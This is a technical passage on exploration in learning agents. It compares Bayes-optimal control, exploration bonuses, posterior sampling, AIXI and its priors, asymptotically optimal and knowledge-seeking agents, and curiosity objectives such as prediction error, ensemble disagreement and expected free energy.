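Here $w'$ is the agent's belief after it applies Bayes' rule to what it observes. A Bayes-optimal agent always takes the maximising action. The equation has no separate term for curiosity, so learning matters only because $w'$ affects later reward. In the two-action case the belief is just the number 0.3. A trial changes it to 0 or 1, and the safe action leaves it unchanged.

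Klenske and Hennig illustrate this with a single-number system like the one in the previous section, $x' = ax + bu + \text{noise}$. The controller now knows $a$, but its belief about $b$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Certainty equivalence uses only the mean and gives the first of these inputs. Minimising the expected cost of the next step gives the second:

$$u_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{a\mu x}{\rho + \mu^2}, \qquad u_{\text{cautious}} = -\frac{a\mu x}{\rho + \mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

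Take $a = 1$, $x = 1$, no input penalty, $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 4.75$. The certainty-equivalent controller applies an input of −2, and the cautious controller applies only −0.1. Larger inputs reveal more about $b$. If the noise has variance 1, an input of −2 cuts the variance of the belief from 4.75 to 0.24, while an input of −0.1 cuts it only to 4.53. The cautious controller's uncertainty about $b$ keeps its input too small to reduce that uncertainty much. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon.

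Caution is nevertheless optimal when only one step remains. With two steps left, the first input also affects how well the controller can choose the second, and in Klenske and Hennig's example the best first input moves away from zero.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, measured what such probing is worth in seven versions of a two-step problem. In one version, the state drifts away from its target of zero, and the direction in which the controller's input will push it is initially unknown. Four standard controllers applied no input at the first step, since a push seemed as likely to hurt as to help, and their average cost over 10,000 simulated runs was 24.10. An approximate dual controller applied an input anyway, which revealed the direction of its effect, and had an average cost of 18.70. The best possible first input gave 17.60.

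In each of the other six versions, the simple cautious controller did slightly better than the approximate dual one and came within 5% of the optimum. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute this to the short horizon and to "accidental learning", meaning that the ordinary inputs were already informative. Deliberate exploration was worthwhile in the one case where simply pursuing the goal produced no data.

The exact calculation is rarely feasible. With two actions and two possible outcomes at each step, planning 20 steps ahead involves about a trillion branches. The control problem has no closed-form solution even with only two steps.

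### Cheaper ways to explore

Practical agents therefore approximate the value of information or replace it with a rule. R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, is a systematic form of optimism. The agent counts its visits to every state-action pair. Until a pair's count reaches some threshold $m$, the agent models the pair as leading to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. After that, it models the pair using the observed frequencies. The agent follows the best plan in this model. Either the plan keeps to well-sampled pairs, so that the model predicts its results accurately and the reward is close to the best available, or it leads to a poorly sampled pair, where the agent collects new data. The number of pairs is finite, so this exploration eventually ends.

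An R-max agent tries the unknown action immediately. It also walks into the side room and tries everything there $m$ times, because the standard algorithm treats all unsampled state-action pairs alike and ignores the knowledge that the room never gives reward. The agent therefore collects data about nearly everything it can reach, which can be much broader than the Bayes-optimal agent's data even though both agents are ultimately trying to maximise reward.

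Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson. The agent draws one model at random according to its current belief, follows that model's best policy for a while, updates the belief, and draws again. In the two-action case, an agent that draws a model at every step tries the unknown action on the third or fourth step on average. It stays out of the side room, since none of its models has a reward there. It is more willing than the Bayes-optimal agent to try actions that are unlikely to be rewarding. If the chance that the unknown action is rewarding is one in a thousand and $\gamma = 0.99$, the Bayes-optimal agent never tries it, whereas the sampling agent does so after about a thousand steps.

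The version with the note shows a weakness, because the agent never reads the note. Each model it might draw already contains a definite answer about the untried action, so the note has no value under any single model. Eventually the agent draws the model in which the action yields a reward and takes the action, which destroys the agent with probability 0.7.

Exploration bonuses are the simplest of these methods. The agent adds an amount such as $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$ to the estimated reward of an action it has taken $n$ times. An agent that compares actions one step at a time tries the unknown action after nine safe ones if $\beta = 0.3$, but never tries it if $\beta = 0.2$. With $\beta$ above 0.5, it eventually enters the side room as well. The agent's behaviour depends heavily on the size of the bonus, and the method adds the bonus whether or not the uncertainty bears on a decision.

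Klenske and Hennig criticise bonuses and posterior sampling in general for not modelling how an action will change the agent's future beliefs. They accept that both methods can perform well when a task restarts many times with the same dynamics. The omission is more serious in a single continuing run, where the agent may never return to a state it knows.

### When the best policy stops learning

Even an agent that could do the full Bayesian calculation might never learn everything relevant to its reward. In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild studied this problem for a seller who doesn't know the demand for a product. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), he showed that a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices and discounts future profit may never learn the true demand, even under the optimal policy.

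*Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) reduces Rothschild's problem to two customers. Each values the product at 1 with an unknown probability $\lambda$, and otherwise at some lower amount $\nu$. A price of 1 sells with probability $\lambda$, while a price of $\nu$ always sells and so reveals nothing about $\lambda$. Suppose the seller initially considers every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and let $\nu = 0.52$. Charging the first customer 1 has an expected revenue of only 0.5, but the result tells the seller what to charge the second. If the first customer buys, the estimate of $\lambda$ rises to two thirds and the seller charges 1 again. If not, it falls to one third and the seller switches to 0.52. The expected total is 1.09, compared with 1.04 for charging 0.52 twice. If $\nu$ is 0.6, the expected total with the experiment is 1.13, compared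 with 1.20 for charging 0.6 twice, so the seller should not experiment.

A longer future makes experiments more attractive but does not make them endless. Let $\nu = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, with a new customer at every step. The seller does well to start at a price of 1. Suppose the first four customers refuse. The estimate of $\lambda$ is now one sixth, so charging 1 again would sacrifice 0.33 in expected revenue. Even if the next customer's answer revealed $\lambda$ exactly, it would be worth only 0.0026 per later customer on average, or 0.26 in total after discounting. This is less than 0.33, so the optimal seller has switched to 0.5 by this point at the latest. Every customer accepts that price, so the seller learns nothing new and never switches back. If $\lambda$ is really 0.6, the first four customers all refuse with probability 2.6%, so the seller has at least a 2.6% chance of losing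 0.1 per customer for ever.

Stopping after four refusals maximises the seller's expected reward. Most runs of four refusals come from markets where $\lambda$ is low, and a policy that kept checking would do worse on average. Yet in some of the worlds the seller considered possible, it settles on the wrong price with a wrong model.

Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that the same thing can happen when the seller may choose any price in a range. Harrison and colleagues give an example with two possible demand curves, in which a customer buys at price $p$ with probability either $1.4 - 0.9p$ or $0.8 - 0.3p$. The curves cross at a price of 1, and a greedy seller can get stuck there, as in the previous section's pricing example.

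McLennan proved that a far-sighted seller's prices can also converge to such an uninformative price, for suitable pairs of curves. A later paper, *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020), describes one way this happens. When the belief is close to the critical value, at which the uninformative price is best, the seller charges something close to that price, so each sale changes the belief only slightly. Learning slows further as the belief moves towards the critical value and speeds up as it moves away, and this asymmetry can draw the belief in. Loertscher and McLennan prove that such traps survive when the seller puts some weight on the future, provided the discount factor is small enough. With a discount factor close to 1, a price close to the uninformative one is generally not optimal.

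Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, show more generally that a discounting agent's beliefs converge under broad conditions, but not necessarily to the truth. Complete learning is optimal in some problems but not in others. A more patient reward maximiser leaves fewer things permanently unlearned, but it still leaves some.

### AIXI and the choice of prior

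One might blame these failures on the small set of models the seller considers. AIXI removes that excuse. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as an ideal agent with no limits on computation and almost none on the environments it considers possible. As *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the construction, it takes the formula for a rational agent that knows the true environment and replaces that environment with a weighted mixture of candidates. For AIXI, these are all the computable ones:

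$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu, \qquad \pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} V_\xi^\pi$$

Here $\nu$ is an environment, $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and $V_\xi^\pi$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in the mixture. An environment whose shortest description is 20 bits longer than another's starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. AIXI is a Bayes-optimal agent with a prior that favours simpler environments. Nobody can run it, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment.

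*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. This still allows poor results in individual environments. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers made the stronger conjecture that AIXI would converge to optimal behaviour in any computable environment. Laurent Orseau refuted this in papers of 2010 and 2013.

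Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, attribute the problem to insufficient exploration. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. The 1% threshold from the two-action case roughly shows why. If "the untried action is rewarded" takes 20 more bits to describe than "it isn't", its weight is about one in a million. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ will then not try the action, and in the environment where the action is rewarded, it loses half a unit of reward per step for as long as it runs.

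Leike and Hutter construct an extreme case of this problem. They take any computable policy $\pi$, such as "stand still for ever", and define an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, the reward is 0 for ever, an outcome they call hell. They then mix this environment with $\xi$ in the proportion 1 to $\varepsilon$, for a small $\varepsilon$, to form a new prior that they call dogmatic. It is a legitimate prior for AIXI because it still gives positive weight to every computable environment.

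As long as the agent follows $\pi$, the hell environment and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. The weight of $\xi$ stays at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $V$ is normalised to the same scale, so departing from $\pi$ can be worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \times 1 < \varepsilon.$$

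If the expected reward from following $\pi$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, following it is the only optimal choice. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent assigns 91% probability to hell and keeps standing still as long as it expects a reward above 0.1 from doing so. It would leave only if it had little to lose.

The hell environment resembles a decoy, but unlike a greedy agent, the dogmatic AIXI considers what it might learn from testing the alternatives. It doesn't test them because it expects doing so to be ruinous. An agent with a well-founded 91% belief in a deadly trap would be right to make the same choice.

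The dogmatic prior is contrived, but it is hard to say which priors a sensible designer should choose instead. The description lengths depend on the choice of a reference computer (a universal Turing machine), and Leike and Hutter note that nobody has found a natural one. This choice hardly matters for pure prediction of a computable sequence, because switching machines changes the total number of errors by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no such guarantee. An agent's prior can lead it to act in ways that prevent it from ever seeing the data that would correct that prior, which a passive predictor would receive regardless of its beliefs.

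Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the warning to other Bayesian agents in environments where mistakes are irreversible. It also identifies an exception for ergodic environments, where the agent can always get from any state to any other. In these environments, a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally if the period it plans for grows without limit.

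### Agents that never stop testing

Some agents have the guarantee of asymptotic optimality that AIXI lacks. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over time shrinks to zero, which allows occasional lapses to continue forever.

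Random exploration is not enough. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider an agent that takes a random action with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. This agent may miss dynamics that appear only at increasingly rare moments. However slowly the rate of random actions declines, some environment has dynamics that appear rarely enough that the agent may miss them.

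Posterior sampling works, in the weak sense, if the agent follows each sampled environment for long enough. The true environment always keeps some posterior weight, so the agent keeps sampling it and gathering data on the policy that is actually best. The agent also samples false environments that predict a higher reward, and it learns that these predictions are wrong by acting on them. The dogmatic prior can delay this agent a great deal but cannot stop it forever.

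BayesExp acts as a Bayes-optimal agent until the expected information gain of the most informative policy exceeds a threshold, which falls over time. It then follows that policy for a period before returning to maximising reward. Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), explores with a probability that depends on the expected information gain, and achieves the strong guarantee under ordinary discounting. Both agents can explore less and less because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount of information to gain. Their ultimate goal is reward, but for some periods they act purely to improve their predictions. AIXI's objective alone does not give them enough data to secure the guarantee.

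A guarantee that holds in the limit may not help an agent in the time it has. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared small approximations of these agents in mazes on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent received a reward of −1 for stepping onto an empty tile and −10 for bumping into a wall. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75. The agent could see only whether the four neighbouring tiles were walls, so the dispenser looked like an empty tile. Each result was an average over 50 runs.

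The approximate AIXI stopped exploring after about 150 steps, and how much of the maze it had covered by then depended on its model. With one model, the agent knew the layout and was uncertain only about where the dispenser was, so after a single reward it stayed there. With the other, it was uncertain about every tile, including whether there were more dispensers. This agent explored significantly more and collected significantly more reward, although it sometimes left a dispenser to look for a better one. In a larger 20 × 20 maze, an agent of this kind explored much of the grid but still settled for a poor dispenser without finding the best one. A knowledge-seeking agent, whose only utility is information gain, came across the dispenser early in one run, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90% of its maze by step 440.

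Despite its guarantee, posterior sampling typically earned less reward than the approximate AIXI agent. It sampled a hypothesis about where the dispenser was, then followed the best policy under that hypothesis, which was to go to one tile and wait, so it searched the maze slowly. The AIXI agent kept moving because each empty tile it crossed made the others more likely to hold the dispenser. The gap narrowed when both agents could plan 10 steps ahead and had the same computing time per action.

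These runs are weak evidence about far-sighted agents, because the agents planned only six steps ahead in most experiments. With their discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, those six steps carry about 6% of the total discounted weight, and a distant dispenser was often beyond the planning horizon. The experiments do illustrate well how strongly exploration depends on what the agent thinks is left to discover. A rival agent that always acted on the simplest hypothesis not yet refuted beat the Bayesian agent in easy mazes without randomness. The rival treated dispenser locations closer to the starting corner as simpler, whereas the Bayesian agent gave every location equal probability and searched deep in the maze.

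### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The worst thing in these mazes is a wall with a 10-point penalty. Cohen and colleagues study what happens to an asymptotically optimal agent when the environment contains something fatal. Suppose that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward for ever. Then, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently out of reach. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. They prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents.

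Roughly, the reason is that an agent that permanently stopped trying a risky course of action would violate the guarantee. Some other computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but there the same course of action leads to paradise. The agent would behave identically in that environment and miss out for ever. It must therefore keep trying everything, and if each attempt carries even a 1% chance of destruction, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is under 0.7%. The definition of optimality does not protect the agent, because it compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position, so an agent trapped where no action makes any difference counts as optimal.

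The theorem describes behaviour in the limit and does not indicate how soon the disaster comes. It also assumes that the agent must succeed in every computable environment, so it does not apply if the designer can rule out some environments in advance or accepts good average performance under a reasonable prior. But the second option leads back to the Bayes-optimal agent, which may refuse a valuable test because the test looks deadly under its prior. It is hard to see how an agent could avoid both dangers using only data from its own trial and error, since it would have to take an action to find out whether the action is deadly or only looks deadly.

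Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that gets some of its data by handing control to a mentor, such as a human operator. It does so more often when it expects to learn more from watching, and the rest of the time it maximises reward under its current beliefs. They prove that its performance at least matches the mentor's in the limit, while the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. But Mentee is not guaranteed to find the best policy, since it may never learn about an action that the mentor avoids, and its exploration is only as safe as the mentor's judgement.

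## Agents whose objective is prediction

Mentee still pursues reward and relies on a mentor for some of its data. A more radical remedy is to drop reward and make prediction the objective. But "an agent whose objective is prediction" can mean at least four things, and the agents it describes collect very different data.

Let $\hat P$ again be the agent's model, with its prediction error at step $t$ in bits:

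$$e_t = -\log_2 \hat P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The error is 0 if the model gave probability 1 to what happened, and 1 if it gave probability ½. Let $M$ be the true model, which the agent does not know. The mutual information $I(M; s_{1:T})$ is the average number of bits that the agent's observations up to step $T$ reveal about $M$.

| Agent | Objective | Data it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Passive predictor | $\min_{\hat P}\, \mathbb{E}_{D}[e]$ for a given dataset $D$ | Whatever others supply |
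| Error-minimiser | $\min_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_t e_t\big]$ | Situations it already predicts well |
| Error-seeker | $\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_t e_t\big]$ | Situations it predicts badly, learnable or not |
| Information-seeker | $\max_\pi\, I_\pi(M; s_{1:T})$ | Situations it expects to learn from |

All four can fit their models in the same way, by minimising the average error over stored transitions. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Latyshev and Panov, 2023) defines the loss of a world model as this average. The passive predictor only fits its model, while the others also choose actions. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent is an error-minimiser, and their knowledge-seeking agent is an information-seeker.

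In the two-action case, the agent predicts the safe action's result with certainty, while its expected error for the untried action is 0.88 bits. The error-minimiser therefore never tries the second action, and would not even if the chance of a reward were 0.6, when a greedy reward-seeker would try it at once. The error-seeker and the information-seeker both try it, learn all there is to learn from it, and go on to the side room.

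### The dark room

Suppose an agent that minimises prediction error is in a dark, silent room where nothing changes. Its model soon predicts every observation with zero error. Outside are ten things it can't yet predict, each of which would add 1 bit of error the first time and none afterwards. Leaving would add 10 bits of error and never reduce it, so the agent stays and collects the same observation forever. An agent that maximises reward and expects to find food outside would leave and collect data about the house on the way.

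A longer horizon does not change this if the room is perfectly predictable. The error-minimiser is a reward maximiser whose reward is $-e_t$, so information is useful to it only if it might lead to an action with lower error, and error cannot fall below zero. If the room is imperfect, a patient agent may leave, but only to find a more predictable place to stay. For example, if a flickering light adds 0.01 bits of error per step, leaving lowers total error after 1,000 steps, provided that the agent can predict everything outside after the initial 10 bits of error.

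The dark-room example comes from a debate about the human mind, which Friston, Thornton and Clark discussed in a 2012 paper written as a dialogue, *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Predictive-processing theories hold that the mind's basic aim is to minimise prediction error. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone asked why, if that is so, people don't just sit in a predictable room. Hunger does not obviously explain why they would leave, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

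The theories explain action as a way to make predictions come true. A thirsty person predicts drinking, and then drinks to remove the mismatch. But as Sun and Firestone point out, the person could also remove the mismatch by predicting that they will stay thirsty, which is often less work. An agent that minimises prediction error and can revise its predictions therefore needs some further reason to change the world instead.

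### The noisy screen

Random noise is the corresponding hard case for the error-seeking agent. Suppose a screen shows black or white at random with equal probability, and a nearby lamp is either always on or always off. The agent starts by treating every probability of white as equally likely and gives the lamp an even chance of being on. The table shows the expected error and information gain, in bits, from its next look at the screen or the lamp, assuming half the screen's frames so far were white.

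| Looks so far | Screen: error | Screen: information gain | Lamp: error | Lamp: information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.279 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.058 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0070 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |

The error-seeker looks at the lamp once, then watches the screen forever, because its error on the screen is always 1 bit. The information-seeker also starts with the lamp. It may then watch the screen for a while to learn how often white appears, but after 100 frames it leaves for anything it expects to teach it more than 0.007 bits per look.

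Information gain falls because it is the agent's total uncertainty about the next observation minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the true model:

$$I(M; s' \mid s,a) = H(s' \mid s,a) - \mathbb{E}_M\big[H(s' \mid M, s,a)\big]$$

For the screen, the total is always 1 bit. Before the first frame, the expected remainder is 0.721 bits, since the true probability of white might be close to 0 or 1, which would make the frames easy to predict. After 100 frames, half of them white, the agent is nearly sure that the probability is close to ½, so the remainder is 0.993 bits and the agent attributes almost all of the total to chance. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) describes the inputs that an information-seeker prefers as "diverse but predictable".

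Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on with a remote control. In both cases the observation is a predictable part plus noise unrelated to the environment's dynamics, and the more noise there is, the more it dominates the objective of an agent that seeks prediction errors. Seeking errors works much better in an environment without randomness, because a good enough model could remove every error.

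### Disagreement among models

Computing information gain exactly requires a belief over all candidate models, which is infeasible for a large neural network. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) replaces information gain with the variance of predictions across an ensemble of networks trained on the same transitions. The agent receives this variance as its reward, which is low where there is plenty of data because the networks' predictions agree.

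Plan2Explore applies this idea inside a world model. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, train five small networks alongside the main model. Each network predicts a compressed form of the next image from the current model state and action. If $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $\bar\mu$ is their average, the curiosity reward is

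$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(\mu_k(s,a) - \bar\mu(s,a)\big)^2.$$

The agent can compute this reward for imagined steps. It cannot compute prediction error for them, because that requires seeing what actually happens. An agent that seeks prediction error therefore tends to return to places that surprised it on the last visit, whereas Plan2Explore can head for places it has never been. When given a task, the agent learns the task's reward function and trains a new policy inside the same model.

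On the noisy screen, black is 0 and white is 1. Five untrained networks might predict 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, a variance of 0.092. After many frames they predict 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, and the variance falls to 0.00005. Each network's squared error on the next frame is still about 0.25. The agent therefore gets almost no reward for watching, even though the networks still predict the screen poorly.

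Disagreement can be a poor approximation of information gain. Sekar and colleagues assume that the amount of noise is the same everywhere. Suppose instead that the noise has a variance of 1 in one place and 0.01 in another, and that the agent's uncertainty about the average outcome has a variance of 0.1 in both. With normal distributions, one observation provides 0.07 bits of information in the noisy place and 1.73 bits in the quiet one, yet the disagreement is the same. The networks can also make the same wrong prediction about a place they have no data from, because they share an architecture and training data, and the agent would then have no incentive to go there.

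### Learning progress

Another approach rewards the agent for improving its predictions. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, the same year he proposed rewarding prediction error. In a simple version, the agent records its error on a transition, updates the model, and receives the fall in error as its reward. The error does not fall on average when the data is pure noise, but one update on one noisy example gives an unreliable measure of progress.

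Hou and colleagues make the measure steadier with a second network that learns how large the previous model's error tends to be in each situation. The reward is that expected error minus the current model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. They prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. These results still allow a large reward to accompany a small gain, so they don't establish that the reward is a monotone indicator of information gain, as Hou and colleagues describe it.

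*Curiosity-Critic* compares the current error with the error that will remain at the end of training. The aim is to reduce error over everything the agent has visited, which would be expensive to recompute at every step. Most of the sum cancels, however. If the error on one transition falls from 5 to 3, then to 1 and finally to 0.2, the improvements are 2, 2 and 0.8, and their total is just the first error minus the last. When future improvements count fully, the agent can therefore use the reward

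$$r_t = e_t - \hat e_\infty(s_t, a_t),$$

where $\hat e_\infty$ is an estimate of the final error. Here $e_t$ is the distance between the predicted and actual observations. A network called the critic learns the estimate from the errors that remain after each update. It has an easier job than the world model, because it only has to learn how predictable something is and not what will happen.

The experiment is a larger version of the noisy screen. Each cell of a 30 × 30 grid shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Cells in one half have fixed patterns that the model can learn, while cells in the other half show a new random pattern on each visit, for which the best possible average error is about 7.07. The agent starts on the random side of the boundary and takes 35,000 steps. The table gives the model's final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

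| Basis for choosing moves | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Random moves | 2.35 |
| Novelty of position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.74 |

The error-seeker's model had an error of 7.07, the same as predicting grey for every pixel, so it had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. The agent had stopped going there within a few thousand steps. Curiosity-Critic spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in that half, compared with 43% for random moves. Its critic's estimate came within 5% of the true noise level after about 400 steps, long before the world model was accurate.

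Random moves did well partly because the grid has no walls, so a random walk easily drifts into the learnable half. The comparison also omits ensembles and any agent that pursues an external reward. Still, three objectives that sound right for learning a model produced worse models than random moves did, which is a clear reason to be wary of such objectives.

Learning progress also depends on the learner. A screen showing an encrypted film might be predictable to someone with the key, but a small network will make no progress on it, so the agent will treat it as noise. Ignoring the screen is a sensible use of limited capacity unless the agent could have found the key elsewhere.

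### Knowledge-seeking agents

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) defines an idealised knowledge-seeking agent that uses a universal prior like AIXI's but needs no teacher to supply rewards, because its only goal is to explore its world. Later designs differ in how they measure knowledge. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes an entropy-seeking agent, which maximises the entropy of its future observations, from an information-seeking agent, which maximises the expected reduction in its uncertainty about which environment it is in.

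The two measures agree when every candidate environment is deterministic, because uncertainty about an observation then comes only from uncertainty about the environment. Both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal by their own standards in this case, according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). The measures differ when observations can be random. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of these agents, a tile next to the starting position produces random observations. The entropy-seeking agents stay and watch it, while the information-seeking agent explores the maze normally.

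Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter prove in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) that the information-seeking agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take, a guarantee that AIXI lacks. This is the strongest theoretical case for the idea that seeking knowledge produces a better world model than seeking reward, although nobody could run this agent.

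Orseau and colleagues also prove that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. The agent has no interest in its own welfare, so the reason is presumably that a trapped agent has little left to learn. In the two-action case, reading the note provides the same 0.88 bits as taking the possibly fatal action, and the agent survives to learn other things. Without a note, an information-seeking agent with a fixed lifetime would put off the dangerous test until its last step, when dying could no longer prevent it from learning anything else.

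### Expected free energy

A pure knowledge-seeker ignores reward, so it is of little use for most tasks. Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, combines preferences with information in one objective. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy, which Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write for a single future step as

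$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(x \mid o)\,\|\,Q(x \mid \pi)\big)\big].$$

Here $o$ is a future observation and $x$ is the hidden state that produces it. The distribution $\tilde p(o)$ gives high probability to observations that the agent prefers, and $Q$ is the agent's belief about $x$, with or without seeing $o$. The first term is low when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The second term is the negative of the expected information gain, so minimising $G$ favours seeking information.

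*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives an equivalent form, which is the expected randomness of observations once the state is known plus the divergence between expected and preferred observations. In this form, the noisy screen's randomness makes it unattractive. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) counts information about the model's parameters and structure as well as information about the current state.

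Preferences can represent rewards if $\ln \tilde p(o)$ equals $cR$ plus a constant, where $R$ is the reward and $c$ its weight. In the two-action case, trying the unknown action once provides 0.61 nats of information (a nat is 1.44 bits), so an agent that looks one step ahead values the safe action at $0.5c$ and the trial at $0.3c + 0.61$. It tries the unknown action if $c$ is less than about 3. If the side room contains one yes-or-no fact with even odds, looking inside has a value of 0.69, which is higher than that of the safe action if $c$ is below about 1.4.

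With $c = 1$, the agent therefore tries the unknown action immediately, even if only one step remains and the Bayes-optimal agent would take the safe reward. If the trial fails, the agent looks in the side room before returning to the safe action. With $c = 10$ it does neither. As with the exploration bonuses in the previous section, the behaviour depends on the size of the weight, and the agent gives up reward for knowledge it can't use. But unlike a bonus for rare visits, the information term is zero for something the agent knows to be pure noise.

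In practice, agents often approximate the information term. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026), which plans in the compressed states of a learned world model, uses ensemble disagreement in its place, much as Plan2Explore does.

### Does the information term answer the dark-room case?

In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues reply to Sun and Firestone that, to keep its prediction error low over a long period, an agent must reduce its uncertainty about the world, so it accepts more error now to have less later. Expected free energy formalises this, and its information term leads the agent to leave the dark room. They add that the term arises "naturally out of the mathematical formalism".

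That last claim is doubtful, and three of the people who signed the reply cast doubt on it themselves. Millidge and colleagues argue that expected free energy is not simply free energy extended into the future. The more natural extension, which they call the free energy of the future, is

$$F_{\text{future}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde p(o \mid x)\big] + \text{expected information gain}.$$

An agent that minimises the free energy of the future is penalised for gaining information, so it explores as little as possible. Subtracting the expected information gain from this quantity gives the expected free energy, which therefore includes an incentive to explore "by construction". "Whence the Expected Free Energy?" proposes that the agent instead minimise the divergence between the future it predicts and the future it desires, and shows that an information term follows from this. However, this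 is a different objective that someone has to choose.

In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) prove that an objective for active inference equals ordinary free energy plus specific entropy terms, and that turning it into proper planning requires a further correction. In three small grid worlds, the agent with all the terms did better than versions without some of them.

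*Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) defends the theory by appealing to preferences instead. It argues that living things have built-in optimistic predictions, such as an expectation of adequate blood sugar that persists through a famine, and act to make them come true. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond that people still would not want to stay in a "Homeostatic Room" that also supplied nutrients and warmth. If the optimistic predictions include seeing friends and going on hikes, they are simply desires. People also try to prevent some of their predictions from coming true, as when someone who expects to drink too much asks friends to keep watch.

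Sun and Firestone also object to the appeal to long-run error, because nobody specifies whether the long run is a day or a lifetime. A terminally ill patient who takes a long-awaited trip is hardly doing so to improve future predictions. In a separate reply, Klein agrees that predictive processing arguably has no satisfying account of motivation.

The question is easier for artificial agents because the designer writes the objective. An agent that only minimises its own error stays in the dark room, while one with the information term leaves as long as it expects to learn enough outside to outweigh any preference for staying. Adding the term solves the problem by changing what the agent seeks, so it doesn't show that minimising error alone is a good way to collect data.

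### Predictors that others supply with data

A passive predictor depends on people or machines for its data. It doesn't choose where to go, so it can't get stuck in a dark room or in front of a screen.

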